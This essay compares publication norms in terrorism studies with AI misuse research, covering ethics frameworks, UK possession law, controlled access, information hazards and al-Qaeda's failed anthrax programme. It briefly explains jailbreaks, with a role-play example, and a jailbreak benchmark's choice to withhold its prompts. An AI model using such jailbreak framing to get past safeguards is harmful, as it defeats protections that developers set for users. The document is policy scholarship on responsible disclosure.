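# Publication Norms in Terrorism Studies and What They Offer AI Misuse Research

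## Why do terrorism research and AI misuse research face the same publication problem?

Terrorism studies examines terrorist groups, their violence and the responses to it, including efforts to counter extremism. AI misuse research is a younger field that studies how people could use artificial intelligence to do serious harm, whether by hacking, developing weapons or persuading people on a mass scale. The two fields face the same publication problem because the people they study can read their work, and so can the people who might stop them, such as police officers, engineers, health officials and the companies that build AI models. A description of a weakness that is clear enough to help someone fix it is often clear enough to help someone exploit it. Making the description vaguer to hinder attackers also makes it less useful to the people trying to fix the weakness.

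Researchers in both fields have therefore needed publication norms, which are shared expectations, written or unwritten, about what to publish, what to withhold and what to share only with some readers. Terrorism scholars have had some fifty years to develop theirs, but the norms are still patchy. Routledge's *Ethics and Terrorism*, a collection introduced by the psychologists Max Taylor and John Horgan, describes ethical issues as "often virtually absent" from discussion of academic research practice, although one of its chapters presents FRETS, a research ethics framework for the field.

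### Terrorism studies as a field

The political scientist Martha Crenshaw recalled in an interview with Defense One (2015) that practically nobody was working on terrorism in the very early 1970s. In *Disciplining Terror*, a history of the field's experts, Stampnitzky argues that the subject itself took shape in that decade. As late as 1968, the United States generally handled hijackings as ordinary crime. By the end of the 1970s, bombings, hijackings and kidnappings were treated as a single problem called terrorism, which had its own community of experts. That community never became a closed profession. Its members could not agree on a definition of terrorism (a survey in 1988 found more than a hundred in use), and self-proclaimed experts kept appearing at congressional hearings, on the news and at academic conferences.

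Terrorism studies gained money and researchers after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Research on Terrorism, 2007–2016* (Schuurman, 2018) counted seven journals that started between 2007 and 2014, in addition to the two that had long dominated the field. Output across the nine rose from 143 articles in 2007 to an average of 367 a year from 2008 to 2016. *Study of terrorism steps up to new level* (Attwood, 2007) reported that scholars had once pursued the subject in the "cracks and crevices" between disciplines, but that universities were now bringing it into dedicated centres. *How did 9/11 affect terrorism research?* (Phillips, 2023) found that the volume of research had not fallen back by 2019.

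*Who Are the Terrorism Researchers?* (Phillips, 2025) identified 1,723 people who published at least two articles on terrorism between 1970 and 2019, about 45% of them at institutions in the United States. Psychologists (281) and political scientists (257) were the largest groups. Another 172 came from medicine and were more likely to study the effects of attacks on people than the causes. More than 8,000 others wrote only one article. Universities have never been the only source of this research. In the 1980s, the US State Department, the FBI and the RAND Corporation, a think tank, each produced more terrorism articles than any single university. Military and police colleges also contribute. Demir and Avcı, who surveyed Turkish research in *Turkish Terrorism Studies* (2017), worked at Turkey's Gendarmerie and Coast Guard Academy. Some individuals run their own archives, such as Jihadology,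 Aaron Zelin's online collection of jihadist primary sources.

This mixture makes norms hard to enforce. A profession with licences and common training can discipline members who break its rules, but terrorism studies has thousands of one-time authors whom editors may never deal with again, and a fair number of regular authors whose employers have their own secrecy rules. Much evidence also goes unpublished for reasons unrelated to danger. *From Gates to Grids*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes a field where governments and, increasingly, social media platforms control access to the best data, and where scholars who get access are slow to share what they collect. A dataset may be unpublished because the researcher is being cautious, has signed a confidentiality agreement, or simply wants to keep an advantage over other researchers.

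### What the two fields could publish

The material that terrorism researchers hesitate over falls into three kinds: attack methods, propaganda, and the vulnerabilities of targets.

Studies of attack methods describe how groups plan, equip and carry out violence. Investigators need these studies to recognise preparations early, but would-be attackers might use them as instructions. How much a text can teach an attacker depends on how much the method relies on tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and that written directions do not convey, such as a baker's feel for dough.

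Propaganda, such as a speech or a recruitment video, does harm by persuading people, even if it teaches them no technique. Scholars still need the originals. Schuurman found that 7.8% of the research items in his sample rested on the study of terrorists' own speeches, writings and similar sources, and RSIS points to an analysis of how the Islamic State's magazine quoted the Quran and to a method for recognising old footage in new videos. Propaganda and terrorist manuals are the usual examples of security-sensitive material, which may be unlawful or dangerous to possess or circulate. Researchers can therefore get into trouble for handling it before they write anything.

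Vulnerability studies examine the target rather than the attacker. The target may be a building, a power grid, a food supply or a public-health service. The most important reader is the owner, who can fix the weakness, but an attacker can use the same study to narrow down where to look.

AI misuse researchers have four comparable kinds of material to release. The most familiar is the jailbreak, an input that makes an AI model produce output its safeguards are meant to block. In a trivial example, a developer instructs an AI homework tutor never to give away answers, and a pupil gets one by presenting the question as a scene in a play. Researchers also write attack code, which generates or submits such inputs automatically. They compile test results, which record how often each model fails and under what kinds of attack. Even results that contain no prompts can show an adversary which systems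 are weak and which kinds of attack succeed. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this about their own work in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, produced for MLCommons, a consortium that builds tests for AI systems.

Finally, a dangerous capability finding is evidence that a model can help with serious harm, for example in cyberattack, weapons or mass persuasion. A harmless example would be a test in which a model locates faults that examiners planted in a practice program. Such a finding is hard to interpret without some measure of uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a given tool or text than with what was already available. If amateur cooks make a decent soufflé half the time with a cookbook and three-quarters of the time with a chatbot, the uplift is 25 percentage points. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes uplift studies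 as comparing people who have an AI model with a baseline such as internet access without one. Similarly, when a scholar quotes a terrorist manual at length, one can ask what the reader gains that a library did not already offer.

The consequences of publishing also depend on where the model runs. When someone publishes a jailbreak for a model that a company runs on its own servers, the company can strengthen the safeguards for every user. It cannot do this for copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines. Anyone can download such a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and keep using that copy whatever the developer later decides. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says open-weight models "come with no undo button". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the leading proprietary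 ones.

### How true information does harm

*Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes two senses of "dual use". The first covers goods with both civil and military applications. The second, which is the relevant one here, covers research done for a good purpose whose results someone could also use to cause harm. In *One Study, Two Paths*, Holtcamp (2012) gives the example of Arthur Galston, a botany student who wrote a thesis in 1943 on chemicals that hasten flowering. Military researchers read it and used his findings to develop the defoliant Agent Orange. Galston had not discussed military tactics, and Holtcamp doubts that a reviewer would have flagged the thesis.

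In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines the broader term, information hazard, as a risk of harm from the spread of true information. For example, a family that posts its holiday dates online could let burglars know when the house will be empty. An attention hazard is an information hazard in which the harm comes from drawing people's attention to an idea, even if the idea is already public and no instructions are given. If a teacher warns a class not to look at the answers in the back of the book, more pupils will look, even though the teacher hasn't revealed any answers.

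Bostrom argues that an adversary must search through countless ways to do damage, most of them poor, and that public discussion shortens the search when it concentrates on the worst vulnerabilities. According to a 1999 al-Qaeda memo, public warnings by the group's enemies drew its attention to a class of weapons. *Topics in terrorism research* (Schuurman, 2019) notes that critics have often called the field's choice of topics too driven by events and too close to government policy. If they are right, the literature concentrates on what worries officials most, which is roughly the selection an attacker would want.

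The fact that information is already public does not settle whether a paper should repeat it. But trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom writes that clumsy suppression often backfires because an adversary who notices the effort may conclude that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. Bostrom lists possible harms but does not try to estimate how common they are or how they compare with the benefits of openness.

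### Between full publication and silence

A researcher who thinks a result too risky to print in full, and too useful to bury, has several intermediate choices.

| Option | What the researcher does | Where the difficulty lies |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Publishes the work without its sensitive passages | Readers cannot check or repeat the missing part |
| Aggregation | Prints totals or averages in place of individual cases | The figures may hide which target or system needs repair |
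| Delay | Publishes everything, but later | The wait helps only if someone uses the time |
| Controlled access | Shares the material only with identified and approved readers | Somebody has to do the approving |
| Private notice | Tells those who can fix the problem | The public cannot press a slow owner to act |

Researchers often combine these approaches. Coordinated disclosure, for instance, combines private notice with delay. The person who finds a weakness first tells those who can fix it and publishes later, usually after a fix or a deadline.

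The difficulty of controlling access helped end one prominent attempt to do so. Two research teams had submitted papers to *Nature* and *Science* on making H5N1 bird flu more transmissible between mammals. In December 2011, Holtcamp recounts, the US government's biosecurity advisory board voted unanimously to recommend that the journals cut key parts and show them only to researchers with a need to know. The journals and researchers agreed, though no law required them to, and *Science* asked the government for a written plan for getting the missing details to responsible scientists who requested them. In 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its recommendation because its consensus was that the research was less dangerous than it had seemed. Ken Berns, a board member, gave a second reason, which was that there was no good international mechanism for forwarding the details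 and no agency would take on the job. *Nature* published its paper that May.

MLCommons decided for itself what to publish. Maple and colleagues give an overall grade for each of the eight AI models they tested, but report the results for each type of harm and each category of attack only as combined figures for all eight. They withhold the prompts and the code, and reserve the complete records for authorised auditors and researchers. Because nobody can take back a published result, they judged the material by the worst harm it could realistically cause rather than the harm it would typically cause. They also had a reason for secrecy that most terrorism researchers lack. Developers who know the test prompts can train a model to pass them, which makes the score less meaningful.

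### Who decides

Authors are the first to decide what to publish, and they may decide badly. The bioethicist Michael Selgelid, quoted by Holtcamp, warned that scientists generally lack training in security studies and so may lack the expertise to judge the risks of publication. Journals decide next, when a finished manuscript is already almost impossible to control. Of 155 life-sciences journals that answered one survey, only 7.7% had a written policy for dual-use manuscripts, and one editor appeared to believe that such a policy meant using two different methods of peer review. These figures are old and come from biology, so they are weak evidence about terrorism journals, though biologists had been arguing about the issue for years.

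Universities can review projects through their committees, though the biosafety committees that Holtcamp asked about mostly considered laboratory accidents. Funders can intervene earliest. A US policy of March 2012 required agencies to review research on fifteen dangerous pathogens and toxins. If a project had no acceptable plan for reducing the risk, agencies could request voluntary redaction, classify the work or withhold the money. States hold the strongest power, classification, but they can't classify other countries' research, as the biologist Ron Atlas pointed out about the United States.

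AI misuse research also involves the company whose product is under study. The same company may employ the researcher, grant or refuse access to the model, receive private notice of a flaw and fix it. It has less control once the model's weights are public. All eight models in the MLCommons benchmark were open-weight, and a developer could decline publication only if its licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking. None did.

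### What a useful analogy has to show

AI researchers have borrowed publication norms before. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) asked whether they should withhold or delay some findings, and cited the precedent of computer security, where developers get a chance to fix a flaw in an important system before the public learns of it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe objected that the AI debate had drawn too heavily on that one field. They argued that disclosure norms vary widely between fields, and that there is no reason to assume any given field's norms will suit AI. They thought openness probably benefits security less in AI than in computer security, and called for structured comparison with several fields.

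Their caution applies to terrorism studies as well. A comparison with AI misuse research works only where publication harms and helps through the same mechanism, and a shared subject doesn't guarantee that. A history of how a militant group raised its funds and a set of jailbreak prompts about violent crime both concern violence, but a reader can do very different things with them. The mechanism depends on what the attacker lacked before reading (information, materials or practised skill), what a defender can do after reading and how soon, and whether anyone can undo the release. In these respects, a jailbreak for a model on a company's own servers is much like a software flaw, because one owner can repair it for everybody. The same jailbreak for an open-weight model is more like a design fault in a thousand finished buildings, each with a different owner, most of whom will never see the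 paper.

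## What do the formal rules of terrorism research cover, and what do they leave out?

Terrorism researchers at universities work under two main sets of formal rules. Ethics committees, called institutional review boards in the United States, examine research proposals before work begins. Criminal law limits the material that researchers, like everyone else, may hold. These rules regulate in some detail how researchers treat interviewees and handle terrorist documents, but they offer an author little guidance on whether an attacker could use a finished study.

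### The thirty questions of FRETS

*The Development of the Framework for Research Ethics in Terrorism Studies (FRETS)* (Morrison, Silke and McGowan, 2021) presents a framework designed for the chairs of ethics committees, who often know little about terrorism research and may be alarmed by the word "terrorism". The framework draws on the research literature and on two authors' experience as committee members. It is meant to supplement existing procedures, and the paper suggests that researchers, students and editors could use it too. The paper calls the framework a first draft and recommends a trial at several universities.

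FRETS consists of thirty yes/no questions under six headings.

| Heading | Questions | What the chair checks |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' rights, safety and vulnerability | 5 | Whether the research puts people at greater risk, and what support they would get |
| Informed consent | 3 | Whether participants agree to take part, and whether asking them endangers anyone |
| Confidentiality and anonymity | 5 | How the team protects identities, and whether participants know the legal limits |
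| Researchers' rights, safety and vulnerability | 7 | Dangers to the team, including distress from violent images |
| Data storage and security-sensitive materials | 4 | Where the team keeps material, how it shares it and who can open it |
| The ethical review process | 6 | Whether reviewers judged the proposal itself or reacted to its subject |

Depending on the question, a "no" may lead the chair to a further question, send the proposal back for changes or block approval. For example, if a team will have to watch violent footage and has no welfare support, the chair cannot approve the project. If a committee rejects a proposal, the chair must also consider whether the committee would have approved the same project on a subject other than terrorism. If so, the reviewers need a clear reason for the difference, or the proposal goes to a new independent review.

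That test rests on the view that most risks in terrorism research are much like those in criminology, sociology or psychology. That view is reasonable for interviews, since a former militant and a former burglar need similar protection, but less convincing for publication, because an attacker may be among the readers.

The first of the four questions on security-sensitive material is whether the project will analyse any. If it will, the chair must establish that the team will store the material securely and legally, that it has a secure and legal way to share what it needs to, and that only the designated researchers will have access. A "no" on any of these three points rules out approval.

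All four questions concern the material a researcher collects. Suppose someone plans to read captured manuals and rank types of building by how easily an attacker could get in. The project involves no interviews, and the manuals will stay on an encrypted university server that nobody else can open. The proposal could pass all four, even though the finished ranking might be more useful to an attacker than the manuals.

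None of the other 26 questions in the appendix is about whether published findings could help an attacker. The closest is whether the research puts participants, "or those indirectly influenced by the research", at significantly greater risk. A determined chair could stretch those words to cover the victims of an attacker who had read the paper, but the follow-up question is only about reducing the risk to participants, and the accompanying discussion is about the people researchers interview. Morrison and colleagues do mention misuse when they argue that secure storage keeps terrorist material away from people with "nefarious purposes", but they mean the stored material, not research articles about it. They advise researchers to think early about how their findings could have a real-world effect and to report them to a wide audience.

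The question about access is also stricter than the authors' own examples. Taken literally, it would stop a team from sharing its collection with other scholars. Yet the authors cite Jihadology as an example of secure storage and dissemination, and Jihadology opens its most sensitive material to registered academics, officials, journalists and aid workers.

### Publication in other ethics guidelines

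In *Online Extremism and Terrorism Research Ethics*, from the same special issue of *Terrorism and Political Violence*, Conway (2021) discusses the safety of researchers and the consent of the people they study online, but explicitly leaves publication ethics for others to examine. Her examples of publication problems are researchers who circulate terrorist content on social media and universities that push their staff to seek media attention, and do not include publications that could help attackers.

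It comes up indirectly elsewhere in her article. To explain why jihadists have not systematically targeted Western researchers outside conflict zones, Conway quotes the observation that groups such as al-Qaeda have often tried to benefit from their adversaries' research. She uses this to reassure readers about researchers' safety and does not discuss what the groups may have gained from that research.

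*The ethics of security research* (Baele and colleagues, 2017) sorts the ethical problems of studying security, conflict and political violence into three classes, which concern the researcher, the subject and the results. Misuse by attackers would fit naturally in the last class. Morrison and colleagues write that FRETS considers the same three kinds of problem, but the "results" class did not lead to a question about attackers. On the effects of research, they take from Baele and colleagues only a warning not to raise participants' hopes, since studies rarely change policy.

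### Why ethics committees overlook the attacker as a reader

University ethics review comes from medicine, where doctors had experimented on people without their agreement. The rules that followed were meant to protect research subjects, chiefly by requiring free and informed consent. Social scientists inherited both the committees and this focus. In *The ethics of researching 'terrorism' and political violence*, Mills, Massoumi and Miller (2019) say that, as a result, discussion is mostly about harm that arises directly from taking part in a study. Committees therefore don't usually consider harm to people who weren't in the study, such as someone hurt by an attacker who learned from a journal article.

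The field's textbooks did little to widen the discussion. Mills and colleagues found no discussion of ethics in a major 2011 handbook of terrorism research or a 2012 reader, and only passing references in a 2004 collection. A 2013 guide to fieldwork gave ethics much more space, but concentrated on consent and anonymity for interviewees. At a RAND workshop on the subject, much of the debate was about whether researchers could hide American government sponsorship from participants in the Middle East. Brian Jackson, a RAND researcher, observed that counterterrorism research aims partly to damage the groups under study, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to protect participants. The worry was therefore that research might harm terrorists and their supporters, and Mills and colleagues' account of the meeting does not mention that terrorists might use research to harm others.

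More recently, scholars have asked committees to protect researchers as well. For *Catch 22*, Whittaker, Pearson and colleagues interviewed 39 people who study extremism and terrorism online. Nine had received death threats, and some who had watched extremely violent material described hallucinations and intrusive thoughts. These harms are good reasons to extend the committees' duties, but the extension would still cover only people inside the project.

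Timing is another obstacle. Morrison and colleagues point out that committees have traditionally dealt with research only at the proposal stage. At that point a committee can assess a plan to interview prisoners, but not the findings, which don't exist yet. Journals and conferences are better placed to assess findings because they receive the finished paper. *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, reports that some leading computer security conferences have begun to require a section on ethics.

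Many projects never reach an ethics committee. Only 14 of the 39 interviewees told Whittaker and colleagues that their projects had gone through ethics review. Eleven, seven of them in the United States, had done empirical research without having to apply. Seven others described their online work as a kind of hobby, which their universities did not see. One doctoral student's university told him that his online project did not count as research on human subjects, so it was not reviewed. A study of manuals, videos or building plans may also involve no human subjects. The work most likely to contain technical detail useful to an attacker is therefore among the least likely to get an ethics review.

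Adding a question about misuse to the committees' forms might not help much, since interviewees complained that committee members did not understand their field. A researcher in North America said that boards could delay a project for two or three years. Morrison and colleagues cite a board that blocked a proposal by the anthropologist Scott Atran. Its chair was an expert on how window tinting and defoggers affect drivers, and someone with that background would find it hard to judge whether a paragraph about explosives was dangerous.

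The interviewees also thought that committees cared more about lawsuits and bad publicity than about researchers' welfare. Several wanted better protection but feared that a committee would stop their work if they were honest about the risks. A senior academic in Britain discussed welfare privately with her doctoral students but not with the university. Others admitted to being "creative" on the forms. An author worried that a finding could do harm would have the same reason not to tell a committee.

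This evidence is limited because the team found interviewees through personal referrals, included only Western institutions, and chose ethics committees as a topic only after a first reading of the interviews. It shows what some researchers think of committees but cannot establish how often committees obstruct good work. A few interviewees had found the review process useful. One said it had made their team formalize habits such as taking regular breaks from distressing material.

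### Possession under UK law

In 2008 British police arrested Rizwaan Sabir, a postgraduate at the University of Nottingham who was researching terrorist tactics. He had downloaded an al-Qaeda training manual from a public US government website and emailed it to a member of the university's staff. Although his supervisor and personal tutor confirmed that the research was genuine, the police held him for seven days. They then released him without charge and warned him by letter that they could arrest him again if they found him with the manual. As Morrison and colleagues recount, an investigation into police conduct later upheld parts of his supervisor's complaint, and in 2011 the police paid Sabir £20,000 to settle his claim.

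Section 58 of the UK's *Terrorism Act 2000*, headed *Collection of information*, makes it a crime to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. The prosecution does not have to show the information was secret, so a copy from a government website can qualify. At the time of the arrest, the maximum sentence was ten years. The section allowed a defence of "reasonable excuse" but did not mention research. Nottingham's vice-chancellor, Sir Colin Campbell, told staff that there was "no 'right' to access and research terrorist materials". He added that there was no prohibition either, and that a genuine researcher would probably have a defence but might spend time in custody first.

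In 2019, Parliament amended this section of the *Terrorism Act 2000* to list academic research and journalism as reasonable excuses, along with having had no reason to believe that a document contained such information. The same reform widened the offence to cover people who only view the material online.

The amendment removes a doubt for researchers about what a court would accept. It would not necessarily have helped Sabir, who was never charged, because the defence applies to people charged with the offence. Police who find a manual on a laptop can still arrest the owner while they work out whether the research is real. In *Security-sensitive research material*, the University of Cambridge warns its researchers that "security-sensitive" has no legal definition and that the legality of holding or distributing a document can depend as much on the circumstances as on the contents.

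Section 58 could in principle apply to a scholar's notes or drafts, since writing down useful information makes a record of it. But publication is not an element of the offence. Two other provisions do restrict what people publish or pass on. According to Better Regulation's *Offences relating to information about members of armed forces etc*, Section 58A makes it an offence to publish information about current or former soldiers, intelligence officers or police officers if the information is likely to be useful to a terrorist. Reasonable excuse is a defence to this offence too.

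The UK's Terrorism Act 2006 bans disseminating terrorist publications, which it defines very broadly. Universities UK's guidance, *Oversight of security-sensitive research material in UK universities*, warns that academic research is not a defence under that Act. A researcher may therefore have a good excuse for holding a terrorist manual and still risk prosecution for sending a copy to a colleague.

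Both provisions cover only part of the publication problem. A scholarly paper on the weak points of a power grid would seem to fall outside them if it named no officers and did not encourage violence. The author could publish it lawfully, however useful it was to an attacker, unless some other rule applied, such as a secrecy agreement.

### Safe storage and its limits

Universities UK first published its guidance in 2012 and has since updated it. Under the recommended system, a researcher declares the use of security-sensitive material during ethics approval and receives a link to a password-protected folder on a university server. The researcher keeps the material there and does not copy it to personal computers or share it with other researchers. The official in charge, usually the academic who chairs the ethics committee, knows the researchers' names and the document titles, but not the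 documents' contents. If the police ask about a suspicious file, that official can quickly confirm that it belongs to a declared project.

The system would have answered the first question the Nottingham police faced, and it gives researchers a clear reason to cooperate, but it does not cover what they write. Universities UK states that registering a project is not a way of reviewing or regulating it, and that a researcher's own writing would not normally go into the store. Most of the documents in the store will be ones anybody can find online. The store is meant to show that a particular copy is for research and to stop the university from adding to its circulation. Cambridge likewise tells researchers, in its *Guidelines for accessing potentially security-sensitive research material*, not to share such material even if it is already public elsewhere.

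This caution makes scholarship harder to check. If researchers may not exchange files, a colleague who wants to check a quotation or a translation must find another copy, and the original may have disappeared from the internet by then. The system is also less voluntary than it looks. Universities UK acknowledges that once most researchers use a store, anyone found with undeclared material will look more suspicious than before.

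A university's promises of privacy also have limits. *Secrecy, coercion and deception in research on 'terrorism' and 'extremism'* (Massoumi, Mills and Miller, 2019) describes a register that the University of Bath introduced for academics who study material that may "support terrorism". The university could share the register with the police, and staff objected that "support terrorism" had no clear definition. Universities UK, by contrast, intended its system to keep research at arm's length from the police.

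Courts can force researchers to give material to the police. In 2015 the police wanted a video that fighters in Syria had filmed and posted on a public website. The website no longer had it, but researchers at King's College London had saved a copy in their database. When the college declined to hand it over, the police obtained a court order under the Terrorism Act 2000. The video contained nothing the researchers had promised to keep confidential, so the direct harm was small. But Morrison and colleagues worried that police and intelligence agencies would come to treat research collections as a resource for investigations.

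The danger is greater when a collection contains material given in confidence. Interviewers for the Belfast Project, an oral history at Boston College, recorded former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland on the understanding that nobody would release an interview until the speaker had died. The police in Northern Ireland began legal proceedings for the recordings in 2011 and obtained some of them, which prosecutors have since used in criminal cases. Controlled access can keep material from the public, but researchers cannot promise to keep it from a court.

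### Rules in other countries

The European Union's 2021 regulation on terrorist content online covers circulation rather than possession. National authorities can order a platform to remove terrorist content within an hour, but the regulation exempts material shared with the public for educational, journalistic, artistic or research purposes. This exemption gives scholars who publish online a protection that Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 lacks. However, it depends on why someone shares the material, not on what a hostile reader could do with it.

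Elsewhere, a scholar's safety may depend on officials understanding what research is. The United Arab Emirates arrested Matthew Hedges, a doctoral student at Durham University, at the end of a research trip in 2018 and accused him of spying. Morrison and colleagues report that he spent seven months in prison. Hedges later wrote that his interrogators often insisted information in his thesis came from secret intelligence sources, when he had cited publicly available academic books. Using public information did not protect him, just as it had not protected Sabir in Nottingham.

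### The state as a misuser of research

Massoumi, Mills and Miller belong to a critical tradition whose members think the field has been looking for misuse in the wrong place. They argue that states are the most powerful actors in this area and do the greater damage. States can distort the evidence by funding research and restricting access to data, and they can use academics' skills to deceive the public or justify human rights abuses.

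In their most serious example of dual-use research, a government caused the harm. The psychologist Martin Seligman had found that dogs given electric shocks fell into a state he called learned helplessness. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, two former military psychologists drew on this work, possibly misreading it, when they helped design the CIA's harsh interrogation programme, which included near-drowning and sleep deprivation. An independent investigation concluded in 2015 that officials of the American Psychological Association had secretly worked with the Pentagon to keep the association's ethical guidelines permissive.

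Some scholars in this tradition have their own norm of delaying or withholding findings that states might misuse. The anthropologist Philippe Bourgois considered delaying his findings on the politics of peasants in El Salvador because he feared that the CIA would use them against insurgents. Massoumi and colleagues accept that such self-censorship may be necessary to protect participants, but consider it a loss to knowledge. The reasoning closely resembles that of a researcher who withholds a weakness from terrorists, except that the feared reader is a state. Massoumi and colleagues also want ethics reviews to consider the effects of research on society as a whole. Such reviews could cover harm by attackers, although Massoumi and colleagues concentrate on harm by states.

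They also describe a case where someone does check finished papers for danger. The Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats, based at Lancaster University, received up to £5 million from Britain's security and intelligence agencies. Under its contract, an agency official reviews every publication before the authors submit it to a journal. The official can ask for changes if the text breaches official secrecy or a confidentiality agreement, or would have a "detrimental impact to national security". The authors may not submit the paper until the official is satisfied.

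Massoumi and colleagues examined 27 of the 31 journal articles that the centre listed between 2015 and 2018. None mentioned the agencies' review. Twelve named a source of funding, and eleven of those named only the public research council that administered the grant. In two articles, the authors' biographical notes disclosed that intelligence agencies funded the centre.

The examination shows that readers were not told about the review, but it does not show that any official changed a paper. Massoumi and colleagues infer from the contract that the process quite likely led to omissions. Their concern is still justified because "national security" could cover both a detail that would help an attacker and a finding that would embarrass an agency. Without disclosure, an outsider cannot tell whether the official removed either. An open review with published criteria would be easier to defend,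 even if the reviewers kept the sensitive passages secret.

Morrison and colleagues answered the critics in their article on FRETS. They regard careful, low-risk work as the norm and do not believe that unethical research is widespread. In their view, government or security agency funding does not make a project unethical, and committees should not reject a proposal solely because of its funder. But they accept that researchers must stay independent and not act as a proxy for unethical practice. They acknowledge that Britain's university funding system, which gives a 25% weight to the effects of research outside academia, may draw scholars closer to officials. They quote Alex Schmid and Albert Jongman's older view that the terrorism researcher should be a "student of combustion" and not a firefighter.

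Neither side offers a count showing how common unethical research is. The critics' documented cases show that serious abuses have happened, but not how typical they are. Morrison and colleagues weaken their own position when they write in their conclusion that many published studies raise serious questions about the ethics of their methods, though they may partly have older work in mind. FRETS also doesn't turn their principle of independence into a working rule. It requires a chair to check whether researchers have good reason to conceal information from participants, which could include the name of a funder, but not to find out whether the funder can alter the paper or stop its publication.

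## Do attackers read research, and does it help them?

Ethics committees rarely ask whether an attacker could use a finished study. How much that omission matters depends on whether attackers read research and whether reading it makes them more dangerous. Some attackers clearly do read it, but the evidence that it made them more capable is much weaker and varies with what the text contains.

A text can help an attacker in four ways. It can draw attention to an idea, give instructions, identify a target, or reveal how defenders work. A newspaper article about theft could do all four if it reported that thieves have started taking garden statues, how they remove the statues quietly, which streets have the best ones, and that the police patrol only on weekdays. An editor who cut only the instructions would leave the other three kinds of help in print.

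### Militants as readers

Jihadist militants have read the academic literature about themselves, and some have republished it. In April 2009 a researcher at FFI, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, described several cases on Jihadica, a blog about jihadist movements. The largest online library of jihadist writing, which belonged to the ideologue Abu Muhammad al-Maqdisi, had recently posted two American studies with Arabic summaries: the *Militant Ideology Atlas*, from a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, and a RAND report on building networks of moderate Muslims. Al-Maqdisi's assistants had also translated a 38-page FFI report on jihadists' use of the internet and added an introduction to its author. A scanned copy of *Architect of Global Jihad*, a book by FFI's Brynjar Lia, had appeared on a jihadist forum and a public archive, and another jihadist site had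 praised the book as "objective".

Much of this reading seems to have been about reputation. One of al-Maqdisi's defenders used outside scholarship in an internal dispute, pointing out in a book that a Christian in Europe had written a doctoral thesis on the sheikh and had answered the claim that he had changed his views. The RAND report was of more practical interest because it discussed how to strengthen the militants' rivals. But nothing in the blog post suggests that any of these texts helped anyone carry out an attack.

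Lia and Hegghammer (2004), in *Jihadi Strategic Studies*, found militants using Western sources for planning. They analysed *Jihadi Iraq*, a 42-page document posted on an Islamist message board in December 2003. Its anonymous author wanted to force the United States out of Iraq by making the occupation too expensive, and thought the best way was to drive away its allies. He drew on US government figures, a report to Congress and American politicians' speeches. He also borrowed from the realist school of international relations, which explains states' actions by their power and interests. He used religious argument in only one early section. Lia and Hegghammer considered the document part of an established genre. In 2002 and 2003, a journal close to al-Qaeda had run a regular strategic studies section, with articles on US intelligence agencies, military doctrine and American fears of weapons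 of mass destruction.

*Jihadi Iraq* also recommended exploiting Spain's general election in March 2004. Three days before the vote, bombs on trains in Madrid killed 192 people, and journalists speculated that the document had been the blueprint. Lia and Hegghammer disagreed, because the document discussed strategy, proposed attacks on Spanish forces in Iraq, and named no targets in Spain. A shorter message from the same group did hint at attacks outside Iraq, but it did not mention the election. Even a document that names the right country and month does not establish that the bombers acted on it. Withholding research would also have made little difference to *Jihadi Iraq*, which relied on budget estimates, troop numbers and an election date, all of which a democracy has to publish.

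### The message of April 1999

The clearest evidence of an attention hazard comes from al-Qaeda's own files, which René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna described in 2009 for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. After the US-led intervention in Afghanistan in 2001, Alan Cullison of the *Wall Street Journal* bought two computers in Kabul. The seller said they came from the office of Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. One file was a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, had sent to Atif on 15 April 1999. Al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying they worried that the weapons were simple to make.

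He had just read most of a book on the subject and was following up its references. He attached a list that included articles from *Science*, *The Journal of Immunology* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, and hoped Atif could find someone to obtain them.

In the message, al-Zawahiri did not name the enemy who had talked too much. Pita and Gunaratna cite a suggestion that he meant William Cohen, the US Secretary of Defense, who held up a bag of sugar on television in 1997 to illustrate the danger of anthrax. A photograph of Cohen with the bag was reportedly found in Afghanistan. If Cohen was the source, no journal's editorial policy could have prevented the harm. George Tenet, a former CIA director, thought instead that al-Qaeda became interested after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Al-Qaeda's interest also predated the message, since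 Osama bin Laden had called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty in 1998. The message is still useful evidence, because attackers seldom explain where an idea came from and al-Zawahiri had no obvious reason to mislead a colleague.

The programme that followed shows how much a group's interest can exceed its ability. It began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Al-Zawahiri believed that finding a specialist would be quicker, safer and cheaper than having the group learn the work itself. The first specialist, a Pakistani microbiologist named Abdur Rauf Ahmed, travelled to Europe to look for a dangerous strain of anthrax. In letters later found in Afghanistan, he admitted that he had failed to get one and asked for more money. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000.

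His successor, Yazid Sufaat, was a former captain in the Malaysian army's medical corps with a bachelor's degree in science. He worked at a laboratory in Kandahar until the US-led invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon it in October 2001. He then tried to restart the work in Indonesia, but the man he approached at a research institute refused to cooperate. Malaysian police arrested Sufaat that December.

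Published science gave al-Zawahiri a reading list and a rough plan, but it could not supply a dangerous strain, a proper budget or a team of experienced scientists. Pita and Gunaratna regard the failure to recruit scientists with access to microbe collections as the programme's defining feature. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and equipment, but the only anthrax it acquired was a harmless strain used to make vaccines.

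The failure is less reassuring than it looks. A US commission concluded in 2005 that al-Qaeda's programme had been more advanced than intelligence agencies first estimated. Nobody knows what Sufaat would have achieved with several more years, because a war closed the laboratory.

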